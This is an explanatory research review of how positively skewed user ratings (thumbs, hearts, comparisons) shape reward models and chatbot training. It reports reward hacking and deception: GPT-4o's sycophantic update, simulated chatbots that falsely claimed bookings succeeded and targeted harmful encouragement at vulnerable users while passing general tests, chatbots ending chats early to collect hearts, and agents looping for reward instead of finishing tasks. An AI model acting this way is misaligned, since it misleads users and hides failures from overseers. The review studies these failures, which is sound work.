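A user who complains in the chat may get the model to fix its answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that thanking the model gets the user nothing. A thumbs-down doesn't usually improve the next answer either, so a dissatisfied user who wants a better one has much more reason to type a complaint than to press the button.

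Satisfied users can also leave without replying. About two-thirds of the LMSYS conversations ended after one answer, so the researchers had to exclude them because there was no reply to analyze. Conversations with feedback were longer than average, as one would expect if people keep writing when something is wrong. Silence often indicated mild disappointment on eBay, but in a chat it may more often indicate satisfaction.

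These differences in who responds could alone reverse the skew. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 8,000 of them good, and users respond honestly. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 0.65% of dissatisfied ones press thumbs-down, the answers will get 80 thumbs-up and 13 thumbs-down, so 86% of the ratings will be positive. If instead 2% of satisfied users write their thanks and 60% of dissatisfied ones ask for a correction, the same answers will get 160 positive replies and 1,200 negative ones, so only 12% will be positive.

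This can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-5 judgements were also based on replies and were mostly positive. The definitions of negative feedback also differed. Rephrasing a request counts as negative in the LMSYS studies, but it may not sound dissatisfied. The models differed too. More than half of the LMSYS conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model than those behind ChatGPT in 2025, and Liu and colleagues describe many of the tasks people set there as ill-defined or unusual. GPT-5 was also slightly less likely than the human annotators to call a reaction bad. A better comparison would apply a single, reliable definition to the thumbs and replies of the same users.

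### How few answers get a rating

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to attach a heart, called a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The share of users who ever give a heart could be much higher. The figure also excludes thumbs ratings, which Meta collects separately.

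These hearts came disproportionately from emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. People who got a correct answer about a tax form are probably underrepresented.

Most answers never get a rating, but the developers of a popular product still have plenty of ratings to train on. If a sample of one in 10,000 of a year's ChatGPT conversations contained about 60,000 rated answers, the full year's conversations contained about 600 million.

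### Too much approval, or approval of the wrong answers

Training on these ratings can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose two chatbots each give 100 answers, of which 60 are good, and users rate all of them:

| | Good answers rated up | Bad answers rated up | Total thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 80 |
| Second chatbot | 40 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 60 |

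The first chatbot gets 20 more thumbs-up than it has good answers. The second gets as many thumbs-up as it has good answers, but a third of them are on bad answers, and 20 good answers got a thumbs-down. Asymmetry bias counts only the surplus of positive ratings, so it is zero for the second chatbot. A developer could compare that chatbot's total with its true quality and find nothing wrong, but a reward model trained on its ratings would learn to favour some of the bad answers.

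### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on user ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses put pleasing users ahead of being right or helpful. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

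In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the update that had made the model sycophantic, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later it published a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

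OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't report results from training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much the thumbs contributed. It also didn't say what share of the ratings were positive, so the case doesn't show that a surplus of thumbs-up caused the problem. OpenAI's account suggests the other fault, that users approve of answers that flatter them, which could happen even if half of all ratings were thumbs-down.

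The ratings may have done as much harm in testing as in training. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and sided with the users. If people reward flattery, a test based on their approval will favour a flattering model for the same reason that the training did.

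### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues provide better evidence, because they trained otherwise identical models with different amounts of user feedback and tested them on real users. They first trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, using a million answers labelled 1 if the user had given a heart and 0 if not. An answer that a user liked but didn't react to therefore got the same label as one they hated.

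All the feedback users gave in this data was positive, because a heart can only express approval. Yet 90% of the labels were 0, meaning no heart, even after the researchers had raised the share of hearts from about 0.1% to 10% to give the reward model enough examples. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also adjusted their data, discarding many complaints so that they wouldn't overwhelm the praise. A model can therefore learn from a very different balance of positive and negative examples than users gave.

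Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot. They rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, and also rewarded two of them for answers likely to get hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
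| Answers containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means hearts rose from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million answers. The answers became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions.

Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. These users were presumably pleased with the conversation rather than the goodbye, but the reward model gave goodbyes high scores, and the chatbot learned to end conversations early. In one case, a user typed gibberish several times and the most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

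The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the low scores.

Hearts carry some information about satisfaction. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. But these figures compare different users, so they don't show that training a chatbot to attract hearts makes the same person more satisfied. Saying goodbye prematurely probably doesn't make users more satisfied.

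### Users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used earlier simulations to explore what could happen if developers trained much harder on user approval. Language models played the users. The researchers collected conversations with a chatbot, trained it towards those with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, and repeated the process with the new chatbot.

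They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and at first assumed that every user would reward some kind of bad answer. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them.

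Not everyone would realistically reward a therapist for this, so Williams and colleagues made most of the simulated users in that setting rate sensibly. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify those users from background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background information described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when Williams and colleagues removed those descriptions.

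The overall share of positive ratings would hardly reveal a problem like this. If 2% of users switched from always pressing thumbs-down to always pressing thumbs-up, that share would rise by only two percentage points. General tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal it either, because the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original.

Two remedies had limited success. Adding examples of safe behaviour helped little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead.

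The main weakness of these experiments is that Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would reward. The results show what a chatbot can learn from such users, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that even a small minority would be enough. If a product collected hundreds of millions of ratings a year and 2% came from such users, that would be millions of ratings, but they would have to be consistent enough for training to pick up the pattern.

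### Praise and complaints as training data

In real chat logs, users sometimes praise bad answers. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. Users tended to praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused, so their praise rewarded the wrong behaviour. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get round the model's safety training, and praised it to encourage it to go further.

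Attempts to train on the praise in chat logs have had modest results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a model on about 8,400 answers that users had praised, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the untrained model 78% of the time. But the figure was 75% for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers, so most of the gain came from training on chat answers in general rather than from the praise. Liu and colleagues trained two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, towards praised answers and away from criticised ones. Mistral-7B improved, but Vicuna-7B hardly changed on a test with short questions and got worse on one with longer, harder questions.

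What users say when they complain may be more useful than the fact that they complained. In a 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked language models to revise answers that had drawn complaints. A larger model fixed 70% of the problems without seeing the complaint and 89% with it, while a smaller model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. The scores came from a program and agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. They agreed well in a second test, on deliberately damaged answers, where feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

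Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies underrated such feedback because they relied on AI judges. When only the revision made with feedback solved the problem in a real complaint, the AI judge preferred that revision in just 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. Liu and colleagues also used AI systems to score their results, so they may have missed some real improvements. But the newer experiments only tested whether feedback helps a model revise an answer, and didn't train a model on the revisions.

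## When a positive skew changes what a reward model learns

Training makes a system favour outputs that score higher than the alternatives, so a positive skew in ratings does harm only if it changes the gaps between scores or makes them harder to measure. The same skew can seriously harm the training of an agent that receives a reward at every step, yet have no effect on a chatbot that receives one reward per answer.

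### The same offset on every rating

In the earlier rating model, adding one point to every rating keeps the items in the right order as long as no rating reaches the top of the scale. A reward model trained on these ratings will score every answer one point too high, so the gaps between answers stay the same.

Developers don't usually maximise the score alone, because a chatbot can drift into strange text that happens to score well. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the standard solution to this trade-off. The ideal trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

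$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators for all possible answers to the prompt, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies both the numerators and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the constant cancels out. For example, if the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers and $\beta$ is 1, rewards of 2 and 3 lead to probabilities of 27% and 73%, and so do rewards of 3 and 4.

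The offset can even differ between prompts, because $Z(x)$ covers only answers to the same prompt. People may rate poems more generously than tax advice, but a chatbot that gets a tax question can't get the extra points by writing a poem. This assumes the reward model attributes the higher ratings to the type of request. If the highly rated poems are also unusually cheerful, the reward model may attribute the ratings to cheerfulness and reward cheerful tax advice too.

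### Positive circuits

A positive offset does matter if an agent can choose how many rewards to collect. When people reward an agent at every step of a task, the agent can earn the offset again by taking another step. If reaching the goal ends the task, the rewards stop too, so an agent that maximises its total reward may earn more by never finishing.

Knox and Stone describe the "positive circuits" problem. A positive circuit is a series of actions that returns the agent to where it started and earns more reward than punishment along the way. A robot praised for most of its moves might earn more by walking in circles than by reaching its destination.

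The discount factor, $\gamma$, determines how tempting the circuit is, because a reward $t$ steps in the future counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 for every step. It can circle forever, or it can take ten steps to a goal and then collect a final reward of 10. The two options are worth

$$\text{circling} = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{goal} = 0.5 \times \frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma} + 10\,\gamma^{10}$$

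| Discount factor | Circling forever | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 13.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| 0.99, with 0.5 subtracted from every reward | 0 | 8.6 |

(Knox and Stone's 2012 paper misprints the sum for endless circling at 0.99 as 100, and their 2015 article corrects it to 50.)

The agent earns the same amount on the first ten steps whether it heads for the goal or circles. It can then take the reward of 10 for reaching the goal or keep circling for rewards worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, so circling is better whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.95, however far away the goal is. At 0.99, the trainer would have to make the goal worth more than 50, a hundred times the reward for an ordinary step. At a discount factor of 1, the rewards for circling add up to infinity, so no finite reward for reaching the goal would be large enough.

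Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone were the first to point out that earlier projects in which people gave the rewards had used lower ones, such as 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for the baking robot. Positive circuits would explain why these low discount factors worked.

The researchers tested the explanation using rewards that 19 people had given while teaching a simulated car to climb a hill. They trained a separate reward model on each person's rewards. New agents then practised with each reward model for 4,000 attempts, using a range of discount factors. Each attempt ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top.

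With a discount factor of 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible performance, meaning the car never reached the top in its last 500 attempts. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of them had the same result. Knox and Stone watched the agents trained on five of the models at a discount factor of 1, and each repeated a circuit. With all 19 models, the agent collected more reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1, where it failed, than at 0. Agents with a discount factor of 1 did well at first and then quickly got worse, so a short test could have missed the problem.

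A weakness of this experiment is that the 19 people had originally taught agents that considered only immediate reward. They may have given rewards that suited such an agent, and they had no chance to adapt to a more far-sighted one.

The maze experiment described earlier avoided this weakness because each of its 42 trainers taught an agent that was already using the discount factor under test. The agents still did worse as the discount factor rose. Those with a factor of 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal five times than those with a factor of 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006), although each group had only seven to ten trainers.

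After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit. Half of the trainers who had given mostly punishment had still created one. A single positive circuit is enough to trap a far-sighted agent, so a trainer can cause the problem without an overall positive skew, although a skew makes these circuits more likely. In each group, the agents that never reached the goal had received a more positive balance of reward than any of the agents that did.

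### Tasks that never end

If the problem is that rewards stop at the goal, one solution is to let them continue. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone sent the agent back to the start of the maze each time it reached the goal and had it treat later rewards as part of the same task.

In the example above, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that kept returning to the goal would then have an expected discounted reward of about 132, compared with 50 for circling. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward would lower both totals by 50, leaving the gap at 82. In any task that never ends, an offset of $c$ adds the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$, to the value of everything the agent could do, so it cancels out, as it does for single answers.

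The experiment supported this. Among 107 trainers, success was about equally common at every discount factor below 1, and the group with 0.99 had the highest share of agents that reached the goal five times. The 2015 article by Knox and Stone also shows the benefit of a high discount factor. They started the agents that had learned the maze on each of ten squares away from the usual route. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 agents found the goal from all ten squares. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 found another way, while no agent with a factor below 0.9 did. Agents with low discount factors had mostly learned which moves people praised, while those with high ones had learned something about where the goal was.

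Making the task endless was not enough for agents that couldn't plan across the whole maze. In a large environment, an agent has to focus most of its calculations on situations close to its current one. Knox and Stone's agents began with an estimate of zero for every square, and because people's rewards were mostly positive, the estimates for familiar squares soon rose above zero. Unexplored squares, including those near the goal, stayed at zero and so ranked lower. Agents that planned locally took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, while agents that updated every square took 70. The offset affected the agents' behavior again because it had raised the estimates of some options and not others. Starting all the estimates at the average reward might help, but Knox and Stone didn't test this.

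Making rewards more negative can also produce bad behavior. If every step brings punishment and the goal is the only way to end the task, the agent will hurry to the goal. Knox and Stone added a pit that also ended the task and was closer to the start than the goal. An agent that receives only punishment would then do best to jump into the pit.

In the version with the pit, endless tasks again gave better results than tasks that ended, at least for agents that planned across the whole maze. When the task ended at the goal or the pit, worse planners were more successful than better planners. Knox and Stone suspect that the worse planners were less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, making an agent better at maximising a skewed reward can make it worse at the task people wanted to teach.

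These were small mazes and simple agents, so they don't show how often language models fall into positive circuits. But the same arithmetic applies to a language model working through a long task. If a reward model gives 0.5 for every sensible-looking step, such as opening a file or running a search, the language model can get more reward by searching again than by finishing. Extra steps add no reward if the only reward is for the finished work.

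### Crowding at the top

With thumbs ratings, leniency moves more answers above the cut-point for a thumbs up instead of adding a constant to every score. The ratings become more alike, so they provide less information about which answers are better.

Information theory measures this in bits. If a share $p$ of ratings are thumbs-up, one rating carries at most

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

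bits. A rating that is equally likely to be up or down carries 1 bit, and one that is certain to be up carries none.

The skew also makes scores harder to estimate. A reward model trained on thumbs typically predicts the log-odds of a thumbs-up, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of a thumbs-up. With $n$ ratings, the standard error of this estimate is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}$, so the number of ratings needed for a given precision grows as $p$ approaches 1.

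| Share of thumbs-up | Most information per rating | Ratings needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 100 |
| 86%, as on ChatGPT | 0.58 bits | 208 |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 526 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 2,525 |

Leniency makes matters worse by shrinking the gaps between the ratings of better and worse answers. Suppose honest raters would give a thumbs-up to one style of answer 50% of the time and to another 60% of the time. If they also give a thumbs-up to four-fifths of the answers they dislike, the rates become 90% and 92%. The second style is still ahead, but detecting the difference with the same confidence takes about eight times as many ratings. The gap in log-odds also falls from 0.41 to 0.25, so a chatbot trained with the usual penalty will shift less towards the better style.

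When ratings crowd together at the top of the scale like this, the reward model gets a weaker signal about which answers are better, but the signal isn't reversed. More data can make up for much of the loss, except when two answers always get the top rating, because the ratings then can't distinguish them. A company with hundreds of millions of ratings may hardly notice the loss, but one that tests a new model on a few thousand users might miss a real difference.

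### Forgiveness that depends on the answer

A reward model learns the wrong thing when raters are more lenient with some kinds of bad answer than with others. The distortion $d$ in the rating model then varies between answers to the same prompt, so it can't cancel out.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to every correct answer. They also give one to 90% of wrong answers that flatter them, but to only 20% of wrong answers that are blunt. These percentages are invented for illustration. If a chatbot is right half the time in either style, its ratings will be:

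| Style | Correct answers rated up | Wrong answers rated up | Total thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 95% |
| Blunt | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 60% |

The chatbot can raise its approval from 60% to 95% by flattering people, without getting any more answers right. Even if all its flattering answers were wrong, it would still get a thumbs-up 90% of the time, and a blunt chatbot would have to be right more than 87.5% of the time to beat that.

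As with the thousand thumbs, you can't detect this problem from the overall share of positive ratings. Subtracting the average rating doesn't help, because the flattering style would still be 35 points ahead. Users' approval would also hide the problem, as it may have in the tests of the GPT-4o update.

Praising wrong answers may do more damage than failing to praise right ones. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with known answers and deliberately added errors to its rewards. They kept the total amount of error constant and found that the model performed worse when more of it came from rewarding wrong answers and less from failing to reward right ones. Their explanation is that a missing reward only weakens the push towards correct answers, while an undeserved one pushes the model towards mistakes.

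In the same experiments, Tan and colleagues tied the rewards to the model's own predictions, as happens when a model grades itself. When those predictions were wrong, tying the rewards to them more closely trained the model more strongly towards its mistakes. Random errors at least partly cancel out over many examples, but errors that keep favouring the same kind of answer add up. The experiments used artificial errors and models that reward themselves, so they don't measure the effect of lenient human raters. They do suggest that ratings do more harm when they are too generous to bad answers, which is mostly what asymmetry bias consists of, than when they are too harsh on good ones.

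### When negative ratings are missing

Non-response makes negative ratings scarce without making any of the remaining ones false. Taking the logarithm of the earlier formula for silence, in which $g$ is the share of satisfied users and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the response rates, gives

$$\log \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \log\frac{g}{1-g} + \log\frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

If the response rates are the same for every answer, the last term is a constant offset. For example, if every satisfied user responds but only one in ten dissatisfied users does, the term adds 2.3 to the log-odds of every answer and leaves their ranking unchanged.

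The offset is no longer constant if users' willingness to give a rating depends on the answer. People whose code won't run may complain more readily than people who got a slightly dull poem, but that matters little because it is a difference between prompts. If users who dislike a flattering answer are too embarrassed to say so, however, flattering answers gain an advantage, just as they do when users forgive the flattery.

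### How KTO learns from unpaired thumbs

Some methods adjust the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, which users don't supply when they rate single answers with a thumbs up or down. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only answers marked good or bad. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

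KTO gives each answer an implied reward, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It compares this with a reference point, $z_0$, which measures how far the model has drifted overall. The value of an example is then

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if people marked the answer good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if people marked it bad} \end{cases}$$

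The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. Training maximizes the values by making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. A crude change that raises the probability of a good answer also increases the overall drift, so $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain. To improve, the model has to learn what made the answer good.

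The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ control how much good and bad examples count, and developers can use them to balance lopsided data. If there are $n_D$ good examples and $n_U$ bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le 1.5$$

With 86% thumbs-up, each thumbs-down would then count between 4.1 and 6.1 times as much as a thumbs-up. This range, which Ethayarajh and colleagues found by experiment, gives good examples slightly more total weight than bad ones. For tasks where avoiding bad answers matters most, such as preventing toxic language, the researchers suggest giving bad examples more total weight instead.

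To test KTO on imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues started with equal numbers of good and bad answers and randomly removed increasing shares of the good ones. Even with 90% of the good answers removed from its training data, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO did better than one trained with DPO. They take this as evidence that KTO can handle extreme imbalance, but their data had more bad answers than good, which is the reverse of a positive skew.

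In another test, they trained Mistral-7B on only one answer per prompt, which is closer to real thumbs data, so the model never saw a good and a bad answer to the same request. Using one answer per prompt removed 72% of the data, but the model still did at least as well as one trained with DPO on all the comparisons.

### What happens when bad examples are scarce

Later experiments removed bad examples as well. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) took a large set of conversations in which people had compared two answers. They marked each preferred answer good and each rejected one bad, discarded 99% of one kind, and trained a model on the rest. An AI judge then compared the model's answers with the ones people had preferred. The last column shows Guo and colleagues' own method, PRO, with its best settings.

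| Training data | Win rate with KTO | Win rate with PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the bad examples, all the good ones | 48% | 51% |
| 1% of the good examples, all the bad ones | 23% | 57% |

KTO worked well when bad examples were scarce, but when good examples were scarce, the model repeated itself and produced meaningless text. That makes sense, because a rejected answer is an example of what to avoid but not of what to write instead, and most possible strings of words are nonsense.

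But good examples may be less essential than the KTO column suggests. PRO also failed at first when they were scarce, with a win rate of 6%, but it reached 57% after Guo and colleagues adjusted how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. That was higher than PRO's 53% on the full data. Much of the drop came from training too aggressively on lopsided data, so the right settings could largely reverse it.

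In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Removing good examples hurt much more than removing bad ones, even though they had adjusted the weights to give good and bad examples equal total influence.

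*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues the opposite, that negative labels carry more information. A "bad" label rules out part of the space of possible answers, while a "good" label only points weakly to one acceptable answer among many. The paper suggests that this justifies KTO giving losses extra weight, but KTO's default weights are equal, and the recommended range leans slightly towards good examples. Results from Guo's and Jindal's teams also count against the claim as a general rule, although it may hold where the main aim is to avoid a few clearly harmful outputs.

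When most ratings are positive, a thumbs-down carries more information than a thumbs-up because it is rarer. If 95% of ratings are positive, a thumbs-down carries 4.3 bits and a thumbs-up 0.07. If 95% were negative, the figures would be reversed. This is a reason to make use of the rare ratings, whether they are positive or negative.

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes an alternative to KTO for unpaired thumbs ratings. Binary Classifier Optimization, a 2025 method, trains the model to tell thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down ones, using the same implied reward as KTO. Lowering its training error also lowers an upper limit on DPO's training error, so it can substitute for DPO when nobody has collected paired comparisons.

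### Scarce labels and false labels

The experiments on imbalance removed examples at random and left the remaining labels unchanged, so they provide little evidence about a skew caused by forgiving raters. In the example of the thousand thumbs, forgiving raters marked 200 bad answers thumbs-up, and giving thumbs-down ratings more weight in KTO wouldn't correct those false labels.

KTO has some protection against false labels. Because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends, an example has little influence once the model has made the answer far more or far less likely than before. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this can stop KTO from learning a wrong label that conflicts with the rest of the data, though it may also make KTO ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. The protection works best against isolated mistakes. If users consistently approve of flattering wrong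 answers, their labels form a pattern that the model can easily learn.

In practice, whether people leave a rating also depends on how satisfied they are. If mildly disappointed chatbot users tend not to leave ratings, as happened on eBay, the few thumbs-down will mostly go to very bad answers, and a model could learn to avoid those without being trained on any examples of merely poor ones.

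## Whether comparisons, better scales or correction remove the skew

Developers can try to remove a positive skew by asking people to compare answers instead of rating them, redesigning the rating scale, or correcting the ratings afterwards.

### Why leniency cancels in a comparison

If a lenient rater scores one answer and a strict rater scores another, their ratings can put the answers in the wrong order. Suppose the lenient rater gives answer A 4 points when it deserves 3, and the strict rater gives answer B the 3.5 points it deserves. If the lenient rater had scored both answers, she would have given B 4.5 points and correctly ranked it above A.

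Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Using the inner score from the earlier rating model, $s = q + l + d$, it puts the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \sigma\big((q_A - q_B) + (d_A - d_B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in KTO. The rater's leniency, $l$, is the same in both scores, so it cancels out. In the example, the quality gap is 0.5, so both raters would prefer B about 62% of the time.

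Comparisons also avoid the ceiling effect, because people can still choose between two answers that would both get the top rating. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked paid annotators to rate two answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale and then say which was better and by how much. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

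Adding comparisons hardly improved the reward models. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, a model trained on the ratings scored 93.0%. A model trained on the comparisons scored 92.7%, but only when its training accounted for how strongly people preferred the winner. Training on the ratings first and then on the comparisons gave 93.7%. If leniency had badly damaged the ratings, the model trained on comparisons should have scored clearly higher than the one trained on ratings. However, the ratings came from paid annotators following written guidelines, who probably have less reason to be lenient than people pressing thumbs-up, so the result may not apply to users' ratings.

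Of the four explanations for the skew, comparisons best address the form of the question, since they give raters no statement to agree with and no top of the scale to choose. They also weaken the motive for softening a verdict, because someone choosing between two answers from the same chatbot can't go easy on one without marking down the other. They do less about selection, because a user who dislikes both answers may close the window without choosing. A trainer who wants to encourage a learner can still pick the more promising attempt over the more successful one.

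The format of comparisons can also bias the results. The annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because they had read the second more recently or because it came from a stronger model more often. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that interface design and the training people receive can change the preferences they express, even when the underlying reward stays the same.

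### What the theory assumes

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mathematically compares learning from ratings with learning from comparisons. It studies a system that takes one action in each situation, receives one reward, and must learn from a fixed set of past judgements.

They assume that raters distort the true reward but keep the order right on average. Their example is a rater who squares every reward between 0 and 1. Two poor answers worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03, so random error hides it more easily. A ceiling effect shrinks the gaps near the top of the scale instead.

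Comparisons have no such distortion in the standard Bradley-Terry model, and the system's shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ judgements. With the squared ratings, it can shrink as slowly as $1/n^{1/4}$. At these rates, a developer would need four times as many comparisons to halve the shortfall, or sixteen times as many ratings.

This advantage comes from assuming that only the ratings are distorted. Ji and colleagues also worked out a simple case with two actions in which the same distortion affects both kinds of judgement. If $v$ is the variance of the random error in the ratings, the numbers of judgements needed to find the better action satisfy

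$$\frac{n_{\text{ratings}}}{n_{\text{comparisons}}} < 0.25\,v$$

Ratings therefore need fewer judgements whenever $v$ is 4 or less, and a $v$ of 4 allows for very large errors when average ratings lie between 0 and 1. Because comparisons work well in practice, Ji and colleagues infer that people are probably less biased when they compare than when they rate. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

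The theory also leaves out the most relevant cases. It assumes that the same distortion affects all ratings, so it doesn't account for some raters being more lenient than others. It also excludes distortions that reverse the order of two answers, which are the ones that train a reward model to prefer the worse answer.

Ratings can be useful even when nobody knows how each rater uses the scale. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider two reviewers who each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the worse paper 0.7 and the better one 0.9, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.1 and 0.3. The lenient reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, but by 0.8 if it is the better paper and by 0.4 if it is the worse one.

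You can exploit this without knowing which reviewer is lenient. Wang and Shah pick the higher-scoring paper with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores. In one version of their rule, the probability is 72% for a gap of 0.8 and 64% for a gap of 0.4, so the pick is right about 54% of the time. That is only slightly better than a coin toss, but rankings from these reviewers would contain no information, because each saw only one paper. Wang and Shah prove that their rule beats a coin toss however the reviewers use the scale, as long as each would score the better paper higher.

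### Two bad answers

A comparison doesn't show how good either answer is in absolute terms. Answers of quality 1 and 1.5 produce the same 62% preference for the better one as answers of quality 4 and 4.5. Wang and colleagues let annotators say that neither answer was valid, but excluded those votes from the training data.

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, each score means something only next to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The best such model that Wang and colleagues trained gave the RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7. Their model trained on ratings predicts a number between 0 and 4, where 4 stands for a perfectly helpful answer, so a developer could use it to throw out every answer below 2. A developer can use a model trained on comparisons to find the best of ten answers, but not to find out whether all ten are bad.

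Comparisons don't determine the constant in a reward model's scores. This does no harm in ordinary chatbot training, but it can matter for an agent that gets a reward at every step. A developer who scores each step with such a model could accidentally create positive circuits, which are loops of actions that an agent can repeat to collect more reward.

### Liking that survives the comparison

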